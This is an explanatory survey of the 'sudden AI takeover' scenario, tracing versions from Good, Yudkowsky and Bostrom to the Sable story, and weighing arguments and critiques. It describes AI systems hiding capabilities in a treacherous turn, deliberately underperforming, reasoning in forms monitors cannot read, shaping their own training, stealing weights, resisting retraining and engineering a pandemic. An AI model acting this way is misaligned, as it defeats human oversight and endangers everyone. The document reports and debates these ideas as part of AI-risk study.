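# The sudden AI takeover scenario: one system far ahead of all others, and human extinction

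## The story, its main versions and the terms used to discuss it

The sudden AI takeover scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. A company trains an AI system, and during training or soon afterwards, the system's abilities grow within days or weeks from about the level of a capable person to far beyond every human and every other AI. Its goals are not the ones its developers intended. At first it behaves as they expect, because it would lose an open conflict. It secretly collects computing power, money and human helpers, and develops a technology that nobody else has. Then it uses that technology to kill everyone. In the most extreme versions, nobody finds out beforehand that anything is wrong.

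The "sudden-takeover story" is the general pattern in which one AI system leaps ahead of all others, takes control and kills humanity. Some authors call it the "brain-in-a-box" scenario, after the image of a single powerful mind in one laboratory's computers. Scientists and philosophers have been developing parts of this story since the 1950s, and its best-known versions differ considerably. In one, the decisive technology is ready in about a week. In another, the AI needs three years, a pandemic and many robots before it can do without people, and the oldest version includes no killing. An objection that defeats one version may therefore not apply to another.

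### The vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. The sudden takeover scenario requires a takeoff at or near the fast end. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom himself concluded that the transition would likely happen "within minutes to years", which covers both fast and moderate takeoffs.

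In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measured takeoff by the growth of the economy instead of the machine's progress. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the usual rate for the world economy, doubling takes more than twenty years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore bring faster growth than the world has ever had. It counts as slow because people would live through several very strange years before the year of explosive growth.

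The two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose AI systems double world output between 2030 and 2034, and in 2035 one of them goes from human level to superintelligence over a weekend. That takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition but slow by Christiano's. Or suppose the transition takes eighteen months, but the economy goes from ordinary growth straight to doubling within a year. Bostrom's definition makes that takeoff moderate, while Christiano's makes it fast. The meaning of "slow" in this literature therefore depends on which definition the writer is using. The strict form of the sudden-takeover story is fast by both definitions, because the leap to superintelligence happens while the world economy is still growing at its usual rate.

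An intelligence explosion is accelerating growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop behind it, in which each system helps build a more capable successor or version of itself, which is then better at improving AI. A "fast takeoff" could have other causes, although people often treat the term as a synonym for "intelligence explosion". For instance, a promising demonstration could attract investors, whose money lets the developer suddenly buy a thousand times as much computing power.

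Takeoff speed matters so much because of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion that Katja Grace (2014) opened for an online reading group, readers tested the idea against historical examples. One offered Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others answered that disease and many local allies were responsible for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a well-known forecaster of AI progress, replied that an AI would find local allies too. The reader who offered the conquistadors also suggested the United States in 1945, with its few atomic bombs. This drew the objection that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

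One estimate from the same discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano, who took part, noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Although he and Bostrom disagree about whether very fast changes in capability will happen, he agreed that such changes would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional in this respect.

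An outcome is unipolar if one system or group holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers or humanity want. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals humans would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a shorter definition, AI that is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it, and lists takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence as a separate danger. Neither definition requires anyone to die. A takeover could involve thousands of AI systems, last for decades and leave most people alive, so the sudden-takeover story is an extreme case.

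The treacherous turn, another of Bostrom's terms, is the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak acts against humans because it expects to win. A warning shot is a visible, survivable AI accident or attack that could move people to act before a catastrophe. An AI that times its turn well gives no warning shot. Molecular nanotechnology refers to proposed machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The engineer Eric Drexler published the main technical analysis in 1992, and every version of the story from 2008 onwards uses the idea.

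### Good's explosion, without a takeover

Fear of a machine takeover is older than the mechanism now used to explain how one would happen. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he did not explain how.

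The scenario's mechanism, an intelligence explosion, came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good described it in 1959 and named it in his paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which most writers date to 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

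That condition is the only hint of danger in the argument. When Gizmodo reprinted the passage in an article on superintelligent machines, it ended the quotation just before the condition, with an ellipsis. Good was in favour of building the machine. His abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, then turns to a theory of how groups of brain cells might produce thought, since he believed that understanding the brain better would help people design the machine. He did not say how long the explosion would take, and he gave his machine no plan or weapon. He assumed only that each gain in design skill would lead to further gains, strongly enough for the process to run away, and the rest of the sudden-takeover story was added later.

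### Yudkowsky's week

Most of those additions come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). Yudkowsky supposes that an AI can make a sudden, large leap in intelligence, and asks what would follow. He says he also thinks this supposition is probably true.

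Yudkowsky begins with speed. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly half a millionth of the speed of light. Physical limits therefore allow a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. Such a mind would experience a subjective year every 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours. It would still have to wait for slow human hands to do anything, and Yudkowsky argues that this delay would be the first problem it worked on. He imagines a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms.

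Yudkowsky uses the term "rapid infrastructure" for what the AI would seek, the means to act on the world quickly and on a large scale. His candidate is molecular nanotechnology, and he sketches one way to get there. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, orders the material from commercial laboratories, and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to assemble it. This produces a very crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build a better one, and so on up to full nanotechnology. Yudkowsky estimates that this would take "on the order of a week" from the point when the AI can first solve the protein problem. For a mind with the millionfold speed-up, that week amounts to about 19,500 years.

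The AI can now rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goal, and unless that goal gives some weight to living things, it uses their matter too. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". People die as a side effect rather than in a war. The AI does not particularly need secrecy, because it acts too quickly for anyone to respond.

The story relies on large assumptions, including the leap itself, the enormous speed advantage, and the idea that thinking can replace experiment. A week that includes courier deliveries leaves very little time for failed attempts. Whether the technology is feasible is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky was open about how speculative the story was. He warned at the outset that each added detail makes a story less probable while often making it sound more so, and he said that the pathway was only something he had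 thought of, and that a better mind would improve on it.

Yudkowsky told the story anyway because a human reader can follow it. He thought people picture a smarter-than-human AI in one of three ways: as a human genius, as a future civilisation with future technology, or as a different species, related to us as we are to wolves. The genius makes for good fiction because the heroes have a chance against it. Yudkowsky thought the species comparison was, on the face of it, the closest to the truth, but people could no more write a story about such an AI's methods than a wolf could write one about guns. His story, with nanotechnology in a week, uses the picture of the future civilisation.

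### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the story an academic form and added a period of hiding, which mattered more for what came later. His takeover scenario has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own design, though at first its programmers make most of the progress. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the system becomes better at designing AI than they are. An intelligence explosion follows, giving the system what Bostrom calls superpowers, including strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technological research.

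In the covert preparation phase, the AI plans how to reach its long-term goals and conceals how capable it has become. If its developers have cut it off from the internet, it persuades them to give it access or hacks its way out. It may earn or steal money, and it acquires more computers. The overt implementation phase starts when the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. Bostrom suggests that this phase might open with a strike that kills humanity, using weapons the AI has already developed and put in place. If those weapons can copy themselves, the first stock could be very small. He also allows that an AI sure of its position might not attack people at all, and that they would die as its construction projects destroyed their environment.

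The argument behind the scenario is more general than the scenario itself. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a chapter-by-chapter outline of the book's claims, the takeover rests on three theses. A superintelligence that has grown from a seed AI could take control of any resource on Earth, including humans. Its intelligence would not determine its final goals (the orthogonality thesis). Whatever those goals were, it would probably seek as many physical resources as possible to reach them (the instrumental convergence thesis). The theses don't specify how long the takeoff would last or what weapon the system would use, so they don't predict the particular strike Bostrom describes, and finding that strike absurd is not an objection to them.

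The main change from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is the treacherous turn. Like Yudkowsky's AI, Bostrom's wins because it is fast, but also because it has lied about itself for as long as it was weak. This requires the extra assumption that a system can hide its abilities and intentions from the people who built it and are presumably watching it.

### "Within the same second"

Yudkowsky returned to the story in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) to kill everyone. The story begins as it did in 2008, with protein design, mail-order laboratories, an unwitting human helper and a crude first factory. In the new ending, the resulting machines copy themselves, spread across the world, wait inside human bodies and act on a timer. He writes that losing to such an AI looks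 at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second", which is the image most people now associate with the scenario.

This version combines Bostrom's secrecy with Yudkowsky's technology, and humans notice nothing at any stage. Yudkowsky explains the timing by the AI's interest in certainty. If it has a 90% chance of winning and nobody suspects it, it can wait until the chance is 99%, and then higher still, so humanity might spend its last week without knowing it was doomed. He also gives a motive for killing people outright that the 2008 chapter lacks: surviving humans could build a second superintelligence, which would be a real competitor.

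Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound, because if a human can think of a plan this effective, a much more intelligent system should find one at least as effective. His main claim is the broader one that a sufficiently capable system with any reasonable channel to the outside world would not find it hard to become independent of human infrastructure and overpower us. A reader's *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* omits the specific plan and says only that the AI could persuade people to carry out its plans, break into human infrastructure, or invent technologies we have no defence against.

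The 2022 version does not say how long the takeoff would last. Yudkowsky mentions AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, but he uses it only to show that human ability is not a ceiling and that events need not leave people time to react. This version also no longer requires an intelligence explosion. Among the kinds of system Yudkowsky counts as dangerous, one improves itself until it is powerful enough, while another is clever enough, as trained, to design the molecular machines and hire a person to assemble them. The argument depends on what he calls the "first critical try". People can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but no one would survive to learn from the first failure of a system that can kill everyone.

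Newer versions of the story also assume a smaller lead over other AI systems. Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer has an AI able to destroy the world, five others will have one. In this version, the first AI to go wrong wins because it acts before the others, and a lead of months may be enough.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, objects to the image of everyone dying in the same second on the grounds that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone in a society like today's died at once, the AI would probably doom itself too, because the systems it depends on would stop working. This is a good objection against any AI that still relies on people for electricity and computer chips. It has less force against the AI in *AGI Ruin*, which is assumed to have self-copying machines that could take over the work. The disagreement is therefore about whether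 an AI can become independent of human industry before it acts, and that part of the story changed next.

### Sable

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The middle part of the book is a story about an AI named Sable, which SuperSummary's guide to the book retells chapter by chapter. Sable is a reasoning model trained by a company called Galvanic. It has a long-term memory, gets better the more machines it runs on, and thinks in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computation) to see whether it can solve famous maths problems.

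About an hour in, Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that Galvanic's monitoring tools can no longer read. The training that discouraged thoughts of escape does not carry over to this new form. Sable concludes that it could achieve more of its goals without its constraints. It cannot reach the internet, so its only channel is its own training. Galvanic will reinforce whatever patterns of thought led to correct answers, so Sable repeats certain thoughts while it proves theorems, in order to have them trained into every later copy. It solves several modest problems but deliberately leaves the most famous, the Riemann Hypothesis, unproved, because a proof would attract attention. The engineers are pleased with the night's work, and days later they release Sable to corporate customers.

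The copies inside those companies begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights, the eight terabytes of numbers that make up the model, and run them on 2,000 GPUs that nobody monitors. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several ways each of these thefts might happen and do not insist on any of them. Sable then tries to improve itself and fails. It has its own alignment problem, because further training would change its goals and it does not understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead, it secretly replaces Galvanic's next public model, Sable-mini, with one of its own design.

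For the next two months Sable-mini gathers resources. It befriends lonely people, runs scams, takes remote jobs under false identities, influences lobbyists and gets access to biological laboratories through bribes, funding and the sale of automation. Three months later, the main threat to it is other AI projects. Sable sabotages rival companies, but it cannot reach some military laboratories that keep their systems off every network. It needs to weaken humanity before one of these laboratories produces a competitor.

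In the story, Sable cannot kill everyone, because it runs on data centres and other industry that people still maintain. It needs a disease that lets it choose whom to save. A specialist copy of Sable, restricted so that it follows orders, designs a virus, which escapes from a research institute in San Francisco. The police arrest a researcher who believed he was making something beneficial, and a string of apparent accidents explains the rest. The infection feels like a cold. Cancer follows about a month later, after the virus has spread around the world.

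Sable gains most of what it lacks from the response to the pandemic. The best hope of treatment is a personal cure for each patient, and Sable-mini needs an hour of computation to find each one. Governments and companies therefore devote every GPU in the world to running Sable-mini, and researchers work hard to make it more efficient. After six months a tenth of humanity is dead. AI researchers are hit especially badly because many were at a conference in San Francisco when the outbreak began. There are now too few workers for anyone to object to automation, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the dead. More robots follow as the cancers return and more people die.

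The intelligence explosion takes place only then, three years after Sable left Galvanic's laboratory. Sable comes to understand its own workings completely, rewrites itself without losing its goals, and repeats the process until it is a superintelligence. From there the plot closely follows the 2008 chapter. After about a week of rapid experiments, the superintelligence has molecular factories better than anything in living cells, and soon afterwards it has machines that copy themselves perhaps once an hour. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people on purpose, and that otherwise those people would die when waste heat from its power plants boiled the oceans or its solar collectors ruined the crops and blocked the sunlight.

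In the book's coda, Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's techniques and Galvanic's mistakes as illustrations, leave the timing open and predict only the ending. They compare this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. You cannot predict its moves, but you can predict that you will lose. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it assumes an opponent already known to be far stronger at the game in question, and for most of the plot Sable is not yet such an opponent.

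### What changed between 1965 and 2025

For Good, for Yudkowsky in 2008 and for Bostrom, the intelligence explosion comes first and gives the AI its power. In the Sable story, the AI takes over most of the world's computing and much of its industry while it still cannot improve itself, and the explosion comes after humanity has in effect already lost. Showing that takeoff will be gradual would therefore answer the older versions but hardly affect the first three years of this one, which depend on other claims, chiefly that the copies of one AI could work together in secret for months and that no rival AI would expose them.

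Much of the difference comes from the kind of AI each version describes. In 2008 Yudkowsky told researchers to assume that an AI would have complete access to its own source code, so it could improve itself by editing a program. Today's systems are neural networks, which developers train rather than write line by line, and Sable's failure to redesign itself reflects that. Yudkowsky also called it "an extremely questionable assumption" in 2008 that large computers are what makes AI possible. He thought that only missing knowledge prevented dangerous AI, and that building it would not require a large, visible installation like those for enriching uranium. Sable comes out of a run on 200,000 GPUs. An AI that needs that much hardware is much easier to locate than one that could be built on an ordinary machine, at least until it escapes.

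If "sudden" means within days or weeks, only the last stage of the Sable story is sudden. Like the earlier versions, the story has a single AI that gets ahead of all others, people who do not understand what is happening to them, and the death of everyone at the end.

| Version | Length of takeoff | Means of killing | Do humans notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Not given | None; the machine may be docile | Does not arise |
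| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A sudden leap; then about a week from protein design to nanotechnology | Molecular machines that put all matter to other uses | Too late to respond |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Minutes to years | A strike with weapons put in place in secret, or destruction of the human environment | Only when the strike begins |
| Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | Not given | Self-copying molecular machines that act on a timer | No |
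| Yudkowsky and Soares, Sable, 2025 | About three years before self-improvement works, then a rapid rise to superintelligence | An engineered pandemic, then molecular technology and its side effects | They notice the pandemic but not who caused it |

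## The case for expecting one AI system to take over suddenly

The takeover stories differ a good deal, but the people who find them credible argue from nearly the same premises. The fullest recent statements of the argument are *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *The Problem*, an introductory essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Rob Bensinger wrote most of the essay, and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it. Bostrom supplied several of the concepts used in the argument. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for a sudden rise to superintelligence.

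Put together, their argument looks like this:

1. General intelligence has a threshold. A system that crosses it can master almost any subject, and nothing keeps it at the human level afterwards.
2. Software has advantages that brains lack. It can run far faster than a person thinks, and whoever has enough chips can run more copies.
3. A better algorithm could suddenly make much better use of computers that already exist, which would put one system far ahead of the rest.
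4. Such a system will pursue goals persistently, and under present methods they will be the wrong goals.
5. Almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and to stop anyone who could interfere, including the builders of rival AIs.
6. A system that plans well will attack only when it expects to win.

If all six are true, the first system to cross the threshold takes control before its makers understand what they have built. The claim that everyone then dies needs a separate argument.

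### The leap from apes to humans

The main evidence for a threshold comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans shared an ancestor six or seven million years ago, recent by evolutionary standards. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and is about three times the size. Yet chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while humans have landed on the Moon. A modest change in the brain seems to have made an enormous difference to what the animal could do.

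Byrnes finds it significant that the new abilities arrived together. Early humans on the African savannah gained nothing from a talent for rocketry, yet the same brain that served hunter-gatherers later invented farming and computers. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", with a recipe short enough to fit in the human genome. People can take up industrial design without a new kind of brain, and he expects that a copy of the right AI would likewise figure out how to do it. His view is more radical than the usual one among AI researchers, who expect that a person or another AI will have to adapt AI to each new field.

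The rest of the premise is that AI will not stay at the human level for long. MIRI argues that nothing is special about that level. Evolution has produced only a few of the possible designs for a mind, under constraints such as the width of the birth canal, which limits the size of a baby's head. Engineers can sometimes get ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. People are also bad at some basic operations of science, such as mental arithmetic. MIRI's favourite precedent is the board game Go, where within about a year programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

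One weakness of the evolutionary analogy is that people with modern brains lived for well over 200,000 years before anyone invented writing. Much of what separates an astronaut from a chimpanzee is knowledge that accumulated over thousands of generations, so the better brain brought power quickly only by evolutionary standards. A defender can answer that an AI would start with that knowledge, since it is already in the training data.

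The other problem, which Christiano raised in *Takeoff Speeds*, is harder to answer. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and hardly at all for science or engineering, so it is not very surprising that a small change could hugely improve an ability that had not been selected for. AI companies select for useful intellectual work at every step, so they should find such gains along the way. This greatly weakens the analogy unless, as Byrnes believes, the companies are searching in the wrong place altogether.

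One version of the claim can also be checked against events. In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Language models have already spent years between those two levels.

### Speed, copies and hardware that already exists

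MIRI asks readers to picture superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal human speed, getting through about two hundred years of thinking every week. This is a hundred times slower than the mind in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. MIRI also adds a qualification that the chapter lacked in this form: thinking ten thousand times as fast does not mean developing technology ten thousand times as fast, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster would not get the shopping done in a hundredth of the time. MIRI expects such a mind to work as space probe designers do, with a great deal of simulation and very few tests, and to favour very small machines or engineered microbes because experiments at that scale are quick.

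The basic advantages of speed and copying are the least controversial part of the case. They don't explain why a single system would get ahead, though, since every developer's AI would have them. For that the argument needs sudden progress in one place. Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles while the remaining problems become twice as hard, progress continues at the same pace. A sudden rise in capability can therefore come from a surge in effort or from problems that turn out to be easy. In an intelligence explosion, effort surges because the AI itself joins the work. Byrnes expects the problems to be easy, so his argument does not require recursive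 self-improvement, which he thinks Yudkowsky overemphasizes. Byrnes argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too, and the dangerous part of the rise will already have happened.

Byrnes thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent. He argues that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which takes them quickly towards existing human knowledge, but it is unclear how they would go much further. He expects a different kind of AI, one that learns the way a brain does. It would have to build its understanding from nothing, so it might look like a minor research topic for years. But once it could reach human level by itself, he sees no reason for it to stop there. He bases this on programs like AlphaZero, which take a lot of work to get to the level of a skilled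 player but little more to get well past it.

He guesses that researchers could train a human-level AI on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. He estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take zero to thirty person-years of research, while the forecast *AI 2027* estimates millions. That would take two years at most, and at the low end a single training run would pass both points in the same week. The chips that companies bought for language models could then run hundreds of millions of copies. Because the work needs so little money and equipment, the developers might still be testing the system at that point, and the world outside would look much as it does now.

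The same reasoning leads Byrnes to expect a decisive strategic advantage. He borrows the term "free energy" for opportunities that nobody has yet exploited but a more capable AI could, such as poorly secured chips, ways to make money, and people it could manipulate. One safety proposal is to have trustworthy AIs use up these opportunities first. Byrnes answers that what counts as an opportunity depends on the AI's intelligence, so a far more intelligent AI would still find plenty after mediocre AIs had exploited all they could.

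A commenter on the essay accepts that a new kind of AI may arrive but disputes the rest. The commenter expects people to have worse versions before the complete one, and to get useful results early by combining them with language models. More than a year before superintelligence can run on a gaming graphics card, somebody with a large data centre should be able to train a system that automates much of AI research. Byrnes argues that a gradual takeoff requires some ingredient that is slow to supply, and he cannot think of one. The commenter suggests the efficiency of the algorithm itself, which might start out a thousand times worse than the brain's and take a while to improve.

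The reply is more convincing on this point, and Byrnes offers little to counter it. His figures follow from his opinions about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the essay, and he labels most of them as guesses. Progress in language models has not changed his mind. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he still predicted a qualitatively different next generation, even though the interviewer had returned to him after finding that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had become surprisingly capable while staying friendly.

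### Why it would take control

MIRI holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Any large project runs into surprises, and a system that can finish such a project must keep finding ways around them. The chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in the limited sense that it finds another plan when one is blocked, whether or not it feels anything. A system that pursued a goal this way in the world at large would treat people who try to switch it off or retrain it as another obstacle, since it would achieve less of its present goal if they succeeded.

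According to MIRI, the AI's goals would be wrong because developers grow AI systems through training and cannot write goals into them. MIRI again compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that now harms their health. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, grants in *Max Harms's Shortform* that the analogy is imperfect and of limited value. Jakub Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, that evolution had no engineer supervising it who could pause it, try out test cases and make changes. Collier adds that today's models learn from human writing, and that their misbehaviour so far has had familiar motives. For example, chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people coming back.

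An AI with the wrong goals would have a motive to take over even if it didn't hate people. MIRI gives the same reasons as Yudkowsky for why it would kill them: it could use the matter in people and in the things they live on, people could build a rival superintelligence, and the AI's industry could make the planet unlivable, which MIRI thinks might take only a few months.

The danger of a rival also helps explain why the scenario has a single winner even when the lead is short. On his forum page, Byrnes separates three arguments for expecting a ruthless AI, which he calls the external competition, internal competition and training arguments. He considers all three "directionally valid".

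MIRI says that even fairly unintelligent people can lie low until they get a chance to act. You learn little about what someone would do with real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Good behaviour from an AI is therefore weak evidence against the theory. But the theory does make an observable prediction, that systems should attempt deception before they are good at it, and MIRI cites early experiments in which they did so incompetently.

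### Would it spare anyone?

Many researchers accept that a misaligned superintelligence would try to take over but doubt that it would kill everyone. Their simplest argument is that sparing humanity would take very little of the AI's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky responds that an AI would not give up even a tiny share of its resources just because it could. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean losing about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but would not give you.

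The comparison shows that people don't buy what they don't want, even at a low price, but it doesn't show that an AI would have no desire to keep humans alive. Rich people do pay for things they care about only slightly. If a gap in the collectors were all the AI had to give up, even a very slight concern for human survival would be enough for it to leave one. An AI that had learned from billions of pages of human writing might well have acquired that much concern.

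In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the new kind of AI he expects would not be even "slightly nice" without some future conceptual breakthrough. That prediction depends on this kind of AI arriving. For a descendant of today's language models, the case depends on MIRI's claim that training produces alien goals, which Collier and Kraus dispute.

Sparing humans may also mean giving up more than sunlight. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that the living world is a store of fuel, and that an early boost would let the AI's probes reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carries them out of range. According to a figure the essay cites from memory without rechecking, burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. By that figure, burning all life on Earth would give the AI about ten days' worth of sunlight. That gain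 would tempt only an AI that gave human survival practically no weight.

The other hope is that the AI would trade with people. Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone worse, since each can concentrate on what they do relatively well. MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger side gains more by overpowering the weaker one. People did not go on trading with horses after the car arrived; they turned surplus horses into glue. The reply seems right, because Ricardo's argument assumes that each side keeps what it owns. If the AI could take everything people had to offer, or make it more cheaply, they would depend on its goodwill.

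An AI that already controls the world could stop people from building a rival superintelligence by taking away their chips, without killing them, so fear of a rival is a weaker reason to expect extinction than it seems. Killing people might be quicker or more certain, and that could be decisive during the takeover. Afterwards, the argument again depends on whether the AI gives human life any weight.

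### Sure of the ending, unsure of the path

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act forcefully soon. They also say that predicting what a superintelligence would do seems impossible. They consider these claims compatible, since a person can be sure that most lottery tickets lose without knowing which one will win. They treat it as close to settled that the AI would have wrong goals, a motive for taking control and the ability to win. They use the nanotechnology, the virus and the dates as illustrations. Byrnes is confident that a new kind of AI will arrive and that the takeoff will be sharp, but he gives only a wide range for when, estimating "probably 5 to 25 years" in 2025.

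This way of arguing works well for methods of attack. An AI could prepare many plans at once and would need only one to succeed, so a flaw in any one plan matters little. It works less well for the premises, which must all be true. If six independent premises each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%. The premises are not independent, and MIRI could fairly say that extinction does not require all of them. But then MIRI's 90% estimate covers extinction by any route, and the probability of the sudden-takeover scenario must be lower.

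Collier argued that the book relies on a fast takeoff but gives the idea two sentences in the introduction. She said its claim that humanity gets only one real try at alignment assumes that existing systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, she argued, there should be several tries. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, and Harms published a rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In her reply to Harms, Collier conceded that she had made the book's position sound too extreme, but maintained that its scenario still needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first general AI and the systems before it.

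Yudkowsky can partly defend his view, because even smooth progress leads to a first attempt at aligning a system that could kill everyone if the attempt fails. But if progress is smooth, that system would closely resemble one that people have studied for months, and similar systems would be running elsewhere. This makes it much harder to justify near-certainty that the attempt will fail.

Kraus also sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the two operate under different conditions, just as tests on Earth do not guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus finds it implausible that a world with an AI as able as Sable would have no meaningful regulation, and that no one would suspect an AI of causing the plague. They reply that "humanity isn't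 great at responding to shocks", but Kraus thinks it would take another book to establish that claim. When he suggests that other AIs might help restrain a rogue one, they answer that people could not steer those AIs either, and that the AIs might cooperate with each other instead.

According to Collier, the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book to the general public, though they were much less certain of its main premise. Even a friendly reader can object to how Sable gets its start. A new technique lets Sable get better the more chips it runs on, and this one invention turns a world of gradually improving AIs into a world with a single dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly needed to argue that such a technique is likely, if that is what they think. If it is only a plot device, the story assumes the sudden lead that sceptics doubt.

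## Rival accounts of how AI systems could take control

Many researchers who doubt that one AI system could suddenly leap ahead still think humanity may lose control. Some expect AI to advance quickly but without a jump, and fear that many systems already at work in companies, governments and armies will take over together. Others think people will hand over work and decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back, without any attack. Both accounts avoid the premises that sceptics find hardest to believe, but they need other assumptions instead.

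### Takeover by many systems

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano bases his case for continuous growth on competition. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one. If the powerful version would be very valuable, the slightly worse one would be worth a large fraction as much, so companies will build and sell it. An AI capable of taking over the world would therefore arrive in a world that slightly weaker AIs had already transformed. Its opponents would have AI too, which would make conquest harder for any single system. But AI systems as a group would already be running factories, writing software and advising governments, so together they would start with more influence than a system confined to a laboratory.

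Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes how such a world could fail. The second of its two parts concerns AI training, which tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems might seek influence for its own sake, and they would score well because systems that do good work get more responsibility. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* explains that this can go on peacefully as long as conditions stay stable, since good behaviour remains in every system's interest.

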